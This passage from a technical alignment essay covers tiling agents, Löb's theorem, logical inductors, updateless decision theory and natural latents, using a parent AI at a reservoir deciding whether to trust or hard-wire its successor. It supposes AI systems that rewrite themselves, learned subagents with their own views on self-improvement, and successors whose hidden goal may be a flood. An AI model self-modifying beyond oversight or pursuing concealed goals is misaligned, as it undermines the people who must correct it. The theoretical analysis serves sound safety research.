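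The theorem needs the narrow band because of self-referential sentences. Suppose φₙ is "my price for this sentence on the later day will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so an inductor gives the combination of φₙ and such a later price a price near zero. The theorem would therefore fail with a sharp threshold. With the band, the inductor can trust its later self in ordinary cases and still expect to outperform it on a paradox like this one.

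The theorem constrains how prices behave as n grows, not the prices on any given day. It also guarantees nothing when the probability that the later price will exceed p shrinks to zero, because both sides then shrink to zero too. It concerns one inductor's view of its own later prices, so a parent can apply it to a successor only if the successor keeps running the parent's inductor.

The theorem also concerns beliefs, not decisions. To decide whether to open the gate, an agent has to ask what would happen if it did and if it didn't, and it will do only one of these. If the agent is a known program, a long enough calculation refutes the sentence describing the other. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that an inductor's probabilities given a refutable sentence are sensible. They compare this with asking a mathematician what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. In 1993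 a mathematician could give an informative answer about elliptic curves. Now that the theorem has been proved, standard logic allows any conclusion.

### Updateless agents

Demski and colleagues start from how agents make decisions. Their agents maximize expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

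The standard illustration is a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Someone who has already seen heads can only lose by paying, and under most decision theories the right choice is to refuse. Before the toss, however, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. An agent that will refuse after heads therefore has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand so that it will pay. An updateless agent already pays after heads, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

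A policy π assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and memories count as part of the observation. Write π* for the agent's own policy, p for its prior probabilities and u for utility. Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time:

π*(o) = the action a that maximizes E_p(u | π*(o) = a).

The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy in one step:

π* = the policy π that maximizes E_p(u | π* = π).

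Unlike ordinary updating, neither UDT 1.0 nor UDT 1.1 conditions its probabilities on the observation o. The two can choose differently when several choices have to match. Suppose you choose between a red and a green button twice, with your memory of the earlier choice erased. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and anything else pays nothing. UDT 1.1 picks green both times. UDT 1.0 picks the button with the higher expected payoff given its guess about the other choice. If it gives probability q to the other choice being red, red is worth $5q and green is worth $10(1 − q), so it picks red whenever q is above 2/3.

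The agents in this model can also modify themselves. A self-modifying action fixes in advance what the agent will do on certain other observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. If we replace every self-modification with its counterpart and write the forced responses into the policy, the new policy behaves identically without self-modification.

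This nearly settles the matter for UDT 1.1. If utility depends only on how a policy behaves, and the agent is not penalized for how it thinks, then any self-modifying policy is exactly as good as its harmless equivalent, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust its later decisions.

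UDT 1.0 makes its choices separately, so an agent that uses it can have a reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1 when those choices have to match. The corresponding theorem therefore adds a coordination assumption: if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions must look at least as good as the agent's action on the same observation. The harmless equivalent of the agent's policy is as good as that policy, so its actions are at least as good as the agent's, and no self-modification is strictly better. Here the agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it regards its own decisions as good.

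### An agent that reasons about its own rule

Their last theorem, also for UDT 1.0, has the agent reason about how it will decide. It uses five assumptions.

- Limited self-modification: each self-modifying action fixes one response, to a different observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: a self-modifying action has the same expected utility as doing its harmless twin and later giving the fixed response anyway.
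- Faith in joint argmax: consider the best pair of actions for two observations. The agent expects to do at least as well on learning that its later action will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair" as it would if it knew that pair explicitly.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later action its own rule picks is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this leads to.

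The reservoir example illustrates the proof. The parent acts in the evening and again at midnight, and in the evening it could hard-wire its midnight action to be b₀. Let V(a, b) be the expected utility of doing a in the evening and b at midnight. Let M be the maximum of V(a, b) over all pairs in which a is not a self-modification.

1. By fine-grained fairness, hard-wiring b₀ is worth V(â, b₀), where â is the harmless twin of the hard-wiring. This is at most M.

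2. By faith in joint argmax, some ordinary evening action has an expected utility of at least M, given that the midnight action will be whichever one belongs to the best pair.

3. By action coordination, that midnight action is the one the parent's own rule will pick, so the condition can refer to the rule instead.

4. The parent is already certain that it will follow its rule, so the condition adds nothing and can be dropped. The evening action is therefore worth at least M without it.

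So some ordinary evening action is at least as good as hard-wiring b₀. The parent does not have to predict what it will do at midnight, and Löb's theorem does not apply because the argument does not refer to proofs.

Faith in joint argmax plays much the same role as the soundness schema. The schema lets an agent infer "this is true" from "my theory proves this", and faith in joint argmax lets it infer "this will be as good as the best option" from "my rule will pick this". Demski and colleagues identify this faith as a weakness, since the agent must know how good its choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

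In a new example where the assumption fails, the parent has a million possible gate settings to choose from at midnight. In the evening, it estimates the value of the best setting at 90, but it values "whichever setting I pick at midnight" at only 80 because it suspects that a hurried search might miss the best one. It will therefore hard-wire the best setting in the evening if it can. The assumption also works in one direction only, so an agent that overrates its own later judgment satisfies it. An overconfident agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions for leaving itself alone.

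Demski and colleagues also point out that the agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, which ordinary probability theory does not handle. The self-describing distribution of 2013 could make this rigorous, but it cannot be computed. They consider the limits on self-modification severe, though they think these could be relaxed considerably. Some limits would probably remain for agents that learn, because an agent that never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself cannot learn from experience how good the change is. They describe all the results as mathematical sketches.

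### Weakening the assumption

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* started from a similar premise, that the expected utility of "I take an action" equals the expected utility of the action the agent will actually take. It suggests that a logical inductor would probably satisfy this. If the two expectations had different prices, a trader could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, then profit when the agent acts and the two become provably equal. This supports the premise in the long run, but it does not help an agent that must judge its own later choice correctly in a particular case.

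*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the 2025 theorems, replaces the faith assumption with a weaker one and claims a reflectively stable result. The agent may undervalue its own later choice, provided that the average gap over many rounds of learning tends to zero. The follow-up also replaces the original proof's four uses of logical omniscience with a single condition on the inductor. It does not appear to have had outside review, but its central idea is easy to check against the steps above. If the parent undervalues its midnight choice by at most g, the same proof shows that hard-wiring can look better than the best ordinary action by at most g.

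A new objection is that an average gap tending to zero is still a weak guarantee for an irreversible act. Suppose the gap is 10 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on, and zero in all the others. By round one million there have been only seven gaps, so the average is 0.00007, but the agent will always face another round in which it undervalues itself by 10. It may rewrite itself in that round, and a different agent would then face the later rounds.

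### Deciding under computational uncertainty

Demski and colleagues prefer the term computational uncertainty for what others call logical uncertainty. Their sketch of a more realistic theorem starts from logical induction, which creates a problem for an updateless agent because such an agent acts on its prior. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so the agent could be bound by bad commitments based on them.

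Demski and colleagues look for a solution in a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and you see some practice tosses before the toss that counts. In one version, Omega asks only what you would do after the practice tosses you actually saw. You should then estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If every practice toss landed heads, you should pay after eight tosses, be indifferent after nine, and refuse after ten. In another version, Omega averages over everything you might have seen, so the best policy is to pay whatever the practice tosses showed. An updateless agent therefore behaves as if it had learned from evidence except where it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues want the same for evidence that comes from thinking, so that a terrible prior does little harm once better information arrives.

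For this, they need to define what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. They use the agent's entire belief state, so a policy maps belief states to actions. But an inductor prices only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence listing all of tomorrow's prices is much longer than any of them. The inductor therefore has no meaningful probability for the observation it is about to make.

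Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, which he had not published and which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix, fills this gap. It starts with a logical inductor Q whose prices already respect "and", "or" and "not". On each day, "small" sentences are the ones that traders actually trade, and all the others are "large". The prices of large sentences do not affect whether a market is a logical inductor, so one can choose them freely. The construction builds a new market P according to these rules:

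- For small sentences, P has the same prices as Q, apart from rounding that becomes finer over time.
- Given that Q's price list on some later day is a particular list, P's probability for any sentence is the price on that list. If it is given lists for several days, it uses the latest.
- Today's price of each sentence is the average of its prices on tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by how likely P considers each list.

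Suppose φ costs 60 cents today, and tomorrow's list will price it at either 90 or 40 cents. P must then give the two lists probabilities of 40% and 60%, because 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60. When tomorrow's list arrives, P moves to the new prices by ordinary conditioning. This makes a day of thinking a Bayesian observation, and P is still a logical inductor.

The rules are not strict enough to make P sensible. P could satisfy them while being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and it would then have given probability zero to every change that actually happens. Demski and colleagues consider the construction incomplete for this reason, and they conjecture that two further conditions would help. The first is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, even for large sentences. The second, suggested by Martín Soto, is that someone who believes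 a general statement should believe its instances to the same extent, however long they are. An earlier project by Demski and Soto produced a version of updateless decision theory for such agents, but it was not very good and led to no tiling theorem. Eisenstat also has a limited tiling result for agents that use a logical inductor to choose their actions, but it assumes that the problem of evaluating actions not taken is already solved.

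Bayesian logical induction might also create a new possibility for the theory of natural latents, which is to use computed beliefs as observables instead of physical measurements. Mediation and redundancy need a probability distribution over observations, and P supplies one over its own future price lists. But Alice and Bob have different price lists, so they would still lack the shared distribution that the translation theorem requires.

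### Keeping one level fixed

Some critics doubt that any of this is necessary, because people predict their own behaviour perfectly well in spite of Löb's theorem, and programmers routinely prove facts about programs even though no general method can decide such facts. These examples are fair, but they don't quite address the problem. The parent at the reservoir can also prove a great deal about its successor, but it can't prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. Human self-prediction seems closer to the inductor's kind of trust, which is based on experience and tolerates error.

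A commenter on Demski's research plans raised the more specific objection that an AI system could keep its learning algorithm fixed while what it learns becomes very powerful. Nobody would then need to show that trust survives complete self-rewriting, and it might be easier to argue that such a system ends up with desirable properties.

Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. Probabilistic results seem strong enough to him and involve fewer suspicious-looking solutions. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, including that these properties tile, than have the system prove that each of its actions is safe. He expects Löb-like reasoning to remain useful for cooperation, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma. By this lemma, if a theory proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then it proves φ.

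The proof starts from the fact that φ implies □φ → φ. The theory therefore proves that □φ implies □(□φ → φ), which implies φ by assumption. This means the theory proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □(□φ → φ), and applying the assumption again gives φ. The proof still works when probabilities replace proofs, because it never uses □φ → □□φ, the condition that has an added margin in Armstrong's version. But as with FairBot, the assumption is natural where finding a proof helps to make φ true, as in an agreement to cooperate, and not where φ is about whether a channel will hold.

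Demski replied that a fixed level, such as an unchanging learning algorithm, does not guarantee that what it learns won't modify itself. If nobody understands the learned part, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Studying what the algorithm converges to would not help, because interesting systems take too long to converge. The commenter thought that good enough guarantees for the whole system would imply that any such agents were contained, but doubted that anyone was close to being able to provide such guarantees. They disagree about whether anyone can establish that the level is really fixed without first solving much of the problem that fixing it was supposed to avoid.

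## Whether shared concepts amount to trust

The parent and the successor at the reservoir use the same sentence for "the village stays dry", yet the parent still cannot approve the successor. This suggests that shared concepts and trust are separate problems, but one example cannot establish it. One argument against this is that an agent can hardly rely on a successor's claims about safety if "safe" means something different to the successor. The arguments below are new unless a source is named, and no outside reviewer has checked them.

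### Each problem without the other

Suppose nothing about the reservoir is random, and the parent knows the rainfall, the shape of both channels and the successor's code, so that a long enough calculation would determine everything that happens tonight. Every observable then has zero entropy for a coherent reasoner, so a constant is an exact natural latent and the conditions are uninformative. The parent, which has to find proofs, still faces the Löbian obstacle because it must infer S → G from □(S → G).

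A fair objection is that this compares two different reasoners. The coherent one already knows whether the channel will hold, so it doesn't need a successor. The parent doesn't know, and if we measure its uncertainty with an inductor's prices or with usable information, the safety of the gate may carry a full bit. With those measures, a natural latent could capture what two separate calculations of the channel's strength have in common. But this doesn't bring the two theories much closer, because neither mediation nor redundancy refers to the theory in which the successor proves things, or to whether its theorems are true.

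Natural latents also exist for reasoners that prove nothing. The reasoners that share the temperature of a gas or the bias of a die as a latent could be simple programs that count outcomes and divide. Such programs have no formal theory or provability operator, so Löb's theorem does not apply to them.

Either property can also occur with or without the other. Suppose the parent and the successor watch the observables from the three-coin example, which share the coin S, and the successor also proves theorems about the strength of the channel. The parent can use those theorems without checking them if its own theory is T+1 and the successor's is T, but not if both use T. This doesn't depend on whether the successor believes that the observables share a coin.

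| | Parent uses T+1, successor uses T | Both use T |
|---|---|---|
| Both believe the observables share S | Translation, and reliance on proofs | Translation only |
| Successor believes the observables are unrelated | Reliance on proofs only | Neither |

Shared concepts and trust can occur together, separately or not at all, so neither implies the other or rules it out. This separation is weak, because it leaves open whether a shared concept could supply one of the things trust requires.

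### True and false reports carry the same information

Entropy depends on how probability is spread over a variable's values, not on what the values are called, so entropy alone can't distinguish a sound successor from one that is always wrong. Suppose there are many dams, half of which have a south gate that is safe to open, and a successor reports "safe" or "unsafe" for each dam. A reliable successor always reports the truth, and an inverted one always reports the opposite. If Y is the truth and A is the report, then H(Y | A) = 0 and I(A; Y) = 1 bit for both successors.

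Swapping the names of A's values turns one successor into the other and leaves every entropy unchanged, so the mediation error, the redundancy errors and the bound in the translation theorem are the same for both. Soundness requires that a gate be safe whenever the successor reports "safe". This is always true of the reliable successor and never true of the inverted one, so no condition stated only in entropies can express soundness.

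The nearest published remark seems to be Wentworth and Lorell's point that agents with equivalent natural latents must still work out which words refer to which latents. The label problem remains even after they do, because two agents can agree that a word is about the safety of the south gate while one uses it to mean "safe" and the other "unsafe".

The reply is that the theory starts from a probability distribution, which does keep the labels. The probability that a gate is safe, given the report "safe", is 1 for the reliable successor and 0 for the inverted one. A parent that knows the joint distribution of reports and facts can compute these probabilities. It can even use the inverted successor by opening the gate whenever the report is "unsafe".

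The parent may not need much evidence to learn the labels. If the successor treats all dams alike, checking one dam is enough. Frequencies can also help. If 60% of the gates are safe, a reliable successor reports "safe" 60% of the time and an inverted one 40%. But frequencies do not help with sentences in general. If a list contains each sentence and its negation, exactly half the list is true, so a successor that asserts all the truths asserts as many sentences as one that asserts all the falsehoods.

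A successor may not treat all dams alike. Suppose it reports the truth about small dams, which the parent can check, and the opposite about large ones, which the parent cannot. Anyone who knows a dam's size can still work out the truth from the report, so the entropies are the same as before. But the parent needs to know the probability that a large dam's gate is safe given the report "safe", which it cannot measure.

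So the reply shows that the theory's framework can express a probabilistic version of soundness, but it gives no reason to believe that version. The self-trust theorem does give a reason for logical inductors, but its proof relies on traders who would profit from any failure of self-trust and uses neither mediation nor redundancy.

### When the successor predicts better

The translation theorem assumes that both reasoners assign the same probabilities to the observables. A parent often builds a successor because it will predict better, and then this assumption fails.

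Two agents whose predictions nearly agree may still not share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell examined this case in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) and called it a potential weakness in their claim. Commenters on the post disagreed about how much it matters. One accepted the counterexample but questioned whether it applies to realistic agents trained on somewhat different data, and another doubted that natural latents ought to survive every small update.

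A new example shows one way that near agreement can fail. Suppose the parent believes that two logs, each 10,000 random bits long, are exact copies. The successor believes the same, except that one time in a thousand the second log contains fresh random bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the parent's distribution to the successor's, a standard measure of how far apart they are, is only 0.0014 bits. Under the parent's distribution, the contents of the first log are an exact natural latent, but under the successor's, seeing only the second log leaves about 10 bits of uncertainty about the first. Whether this is serious depends on the standard, because a guess that the logs match is still right 999 times in a thousand.

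The parent's prospects are better if the successor starts from the parent's beliefs and then learns from observation. A deterministic latent, f₁(X₁), translates under the successor's own probabilities if the successor's latent mediates and X₂ still reveals f₁(X₁). Let D be whatever the successor learns before it sees X₁ and X₂. Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, so

H(f₁(X₁) | X₂, D) ≤ H(f₁(X₁) | X₂).

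The left side is the average of the successor's possible redundancy errors, weighted by the probability the parent gives each possible D. The parent therefore expects the error not to grow on average. If its own error is 0.001 bits, it should give a probability of at most 1% to the successor's error exceeding 0.1 bits. If the parent gave a particular discovery probability α, that discovery can increase the error by a factor of at most 1/α.

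This protection is weakest where the parent was confident and wrong. Suppose a reservoir has two gauges that each report whether the river is in flood, which is as likely as not. The parent gives a one-in-a-million chance that the downstream gauge has come loose and reports at random, so its redundancy error is about 0.00001 bits. The successor then inspects the gauge and finds it loose. In the successor's model, the readings are independent, a constant mediates between them, and the flood that both gauges were supposed to show has no counterpart. The successor has made no mistake, and the parent would agree with it after seeing the same evidence.

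The inequality doesn't cover a successor that adopts a hypothesis to which the parent gave zero probability, as in the example of the two logs. It covers learning by observation, but it covers learning by thinking only if thinking amounts to conditioning, as in Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction.

Redundancy is also only one of the two conditions that make a concept natural. The parent's latent may still be a function of the successor's but no longer explain the whole connection between the observables. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) proves a theorem that covers both conditions. If a latent is natural over an average of several distributions, and stays natural when the weights in the average change, then it is approximately natural over each of them. A parent that is unsure which model of the river is right could use this as a test before it hands over, by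 varying the weights on its candidate models and keeping only the concepts that stay natural. The test does not cover models that are not among the candidates.

The two agents do not need to build their models independently. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* assumes that they do, apart from seeing the same data, and a successor violates this assumption because its parent built it. But independence is not a premise of the 2025 theorem, and a deterministic latent does not need it, since nothing outside X₁ can affect the value of f₁(X₁). A common origin can even make translation easier, because the parent can copy its concept into the successor's code.

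### Goals on an old map

*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* asked what happens to an agent's goals when the agent improves its map-making process. Can it safely translate goals stated on the old, less reliable map to the new one, and did those goals make sense in the territory to begin with? The question is pressing because human values refer to latent variables rather than the raw state of the world, a difficulty that *Why Care About Natural Latents?* calls the pointers problem.

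The translation theorem gives a partial answer. Wentworth and Lorell apply it to science, where, for example, general relativity has to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the right circumstances. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory's latents explain all the interactions between those parts, then the old theory's natural latents are functions of the new theory's latents. A scientist can therefore check whether a concept is compatible with theories that nobody has thought of yet.

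The same reasoning applies to the village. The parent represents a flood as a single water level and can recognize one from a street camera or from sensors in the cellars. The successor uses soil pressure and groundwater flow. If the successor's variables explain why the camera and the sensors agree, they determine whether there is a flood, so the goal "no flood" has a meaning in the new model. This also partly answers the second half of the question, because if the parent's predictions were right, its concept tracked something that both the camera and sensor readings depend on.

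However, the guarantee applies only to situations that are likely under the shared distribution, and a successor acts to change the situation. Suppose the successor installs pumps that keep the streets dry while groundwater fills the cellars. The camera then shows no flood, while the sensors detect one. Before the pumps, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always had the same value. This redundancy made the concept easy to translate, but it also meant that the theory treated the two as one concept, so it has no rule for deciding which of them was the goal once they differ.

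Even so, translation supplies a step that the original reservoir example took for granted. Suppose the successor uses the sentence G′ to say that the village is dry, and the parent uses G. When the successor proves S → G′ and opens the gate, the parent still needs to establish that what the successor proved is true, so that G′ holds, and that G holds whenever G′ does. Löb's theorem obstructs the first step. The translation theorem addresses the second, which is trivial when both agents use the same sentence.

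This is probably the best case against complete separation, and it is stronger for some kinds of trust than for others. Demski and colleagues list four cases where results about trust are useful: AI systems that keep their safety properties, rational agents in general, humans deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and AI systems that leave humans free to correct them. An AI system that makes a faster copy of itself can reuse its own vocabulary, but a human and an AI system start without a common one, so for them the step from G′ to G may be as hard as the other step.

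The two steps together can give a weak guarantee if one of the guarantees is only an average. Suppose the successor is right 95% of the time when it claims G′, and G and G′ disagree on 2% of all nights. If the successor makes its claim on only one night in ten, all the disagreements could fall on those nights, so G and G′ could disagree on 20% of them. The parent can then be sure only that G holds on at least 75% of those nights, rather than the 93% that subtracting 2% from 95% would suggest.

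*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* gives examples of questions that do not inherently involve abstraction, including how an agent could rewrite its code to run faster without changing its inputs and outputs. Wentworth's intuition was that such problems are usually easier. The parent at the reservoir wants almost exactly this, a faster reasoner with the same theory and goal, and it already faces the Löbian obstacle. His intuition may be right about most engineering problems of this kind, but it seems wrong about this one.

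### Two kinds of abstract reasoning

The parent cannot avoid the step from proof to truth by predicting each of the successor's moves. In a paper on how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares argue that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor abstractly. The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that a theory of trust must allow for this limit on prediction.

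Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, illustrates the principle with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they believed it was trying to win because they understood how it searched through possible sequences of moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as we become more confident in a chess program's strength, we become surer of the result and less sure of the next move.

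In the theory of tiling agents, a parent reasons abstractly about its successor when it mentions the successor's actions only inside general statements, such as "for every action a, if the successor takes a, then G". In the theory of natural latents, reasoning abstractly means keeping a summary of the successor and throwing away the rest. Both ignore detail. For example, a proof about the successor may use only the fact that it acts after finding a proof, not how it searches. But the two kinds of reasoning treat exceptions differently.

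Suppose all but one in 10,000 of the successor's actions are safe, and the unsafe ones follow no visible pattern. The summary "its actions are safe" leaves only 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about each action, which is a very small error by the standards of natural latents. But as a claim about every action, the summary is false. The small risks add up over many actions, which was Yudkowsky's reason for wanting proof.

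Proof has the opposite weakness, because a single harmless exception makes a general statement unprovable. Deep Blue lost one game in a match it won, so "every move it makes leads to victory" was false, and nobody could have proved it. Its programmers' belief about it was closer to a summary. The Deep Blue example that Arbital uses to explain the principle therefore fits the probabilistic sense of abstraction better than the logical sense, even though tiling theory has mostly developed the latter.

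Finding a summary may also take a lot of computation. A comment under *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* mentions research on games with hidden information, where finding a nearly optimal abstraction typically takes at least as much computation as solving the whole game. If the same were true of successors, finding the best summary of a smarter successor would take a parent at least as much computation as predicting it, and the Vingean principle rules out such prediction. The parent can avoid the search by designing the successor so that a useful summary is true of it from the start.

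Software verification has a current version of the logical approach. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin argues that a program that can modify itself should have to attach a proof to each modification, which would make it possible to prove properties of the whole system. She thinks the idea is worth revisiting because verification and large language models have improved. A fixed checker can test each proof without reflection. Löb's theorem matters only if the system also has to prove, in the checker's own theory, that whatever the checker accepts is true.

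### The successor's goal as a latent

If the parent wants a summary of the successor, the most useful one would be its goal. A goal is a latent variable, since nobody observes it directly. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe treat goals as something to infer from behavior. They model how an agent with a given goal would act, assuming that it tends to act rationally within the constraints of its environment, and then invert the model to infer the goal from the agent's actions. In a simple animated world, the inferred goal can be used to predict what the agent will do in new situations or when the constraints change.

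Let X₁ and X₂ be records of the successor's behaviour in two consecutive months. Suppose its goal is either to keep the village dry or to save water, and the parent considers both equally likely. Each month has ten nights on which the goals conflict. On each of these nights, the successor releases water with probability 0.9 if it wants a dry village and 0.1 if it wants to save water. If the nights are independent given the goal, the goal mediates exactly between X₁ and X₂. The goal is also nearly redundant, because either month's record alone leaves only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about it on average.

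The goal is then an approximate natural latent of the behaviour. If an observer shares the parent's probabilities and has some latent that fully explains why the two months resemble each other, that latent determines the goal to within about 0.006 bits. This helps the parent, which can attribute a goal to the successor without predicting its behaviour on any particular night. Other observers will have the same concept of that goal even if they describe it differently.

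The example works because the parent already knows what the successor believes. Suppose instead that the successor opens the south gate in every storm. It may want the village to stay dry and wrongly believe that the channel will hold, or it may want a flood and know that the channel will fail. The records are the same in both cases, so each month leaves the parent with one bit of uncertainty about the goal. The natural latent is only the disposition to open the south gate in storms. The parent could separate the two cases by telling the successor how strong the channel is, because only a successor that wants a dry village would then stop. But that is a new situation, and the old records don't show how the successor would respond to it.

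Knowing the successor's goal would not tell the parent whether to trust it either. Under Demski and colleagues' definition, the parent trusts the successor if it would not prefer to modify it. Two successors might both aim to keep the village dry, but one uses a sound theory and the other uses a theory with a false axiom about the south channel. If no storm has yet been heavy enough for the axiom to affect a decision, their records match and the parent attributes the same goal to both. It would still want to modify the one with the false axiom. To tell which one it has, the parent must judge whether the successor's theorems are true, and if the successor uses the parent's own theory, Löb's theorem limits how much a proof can help.
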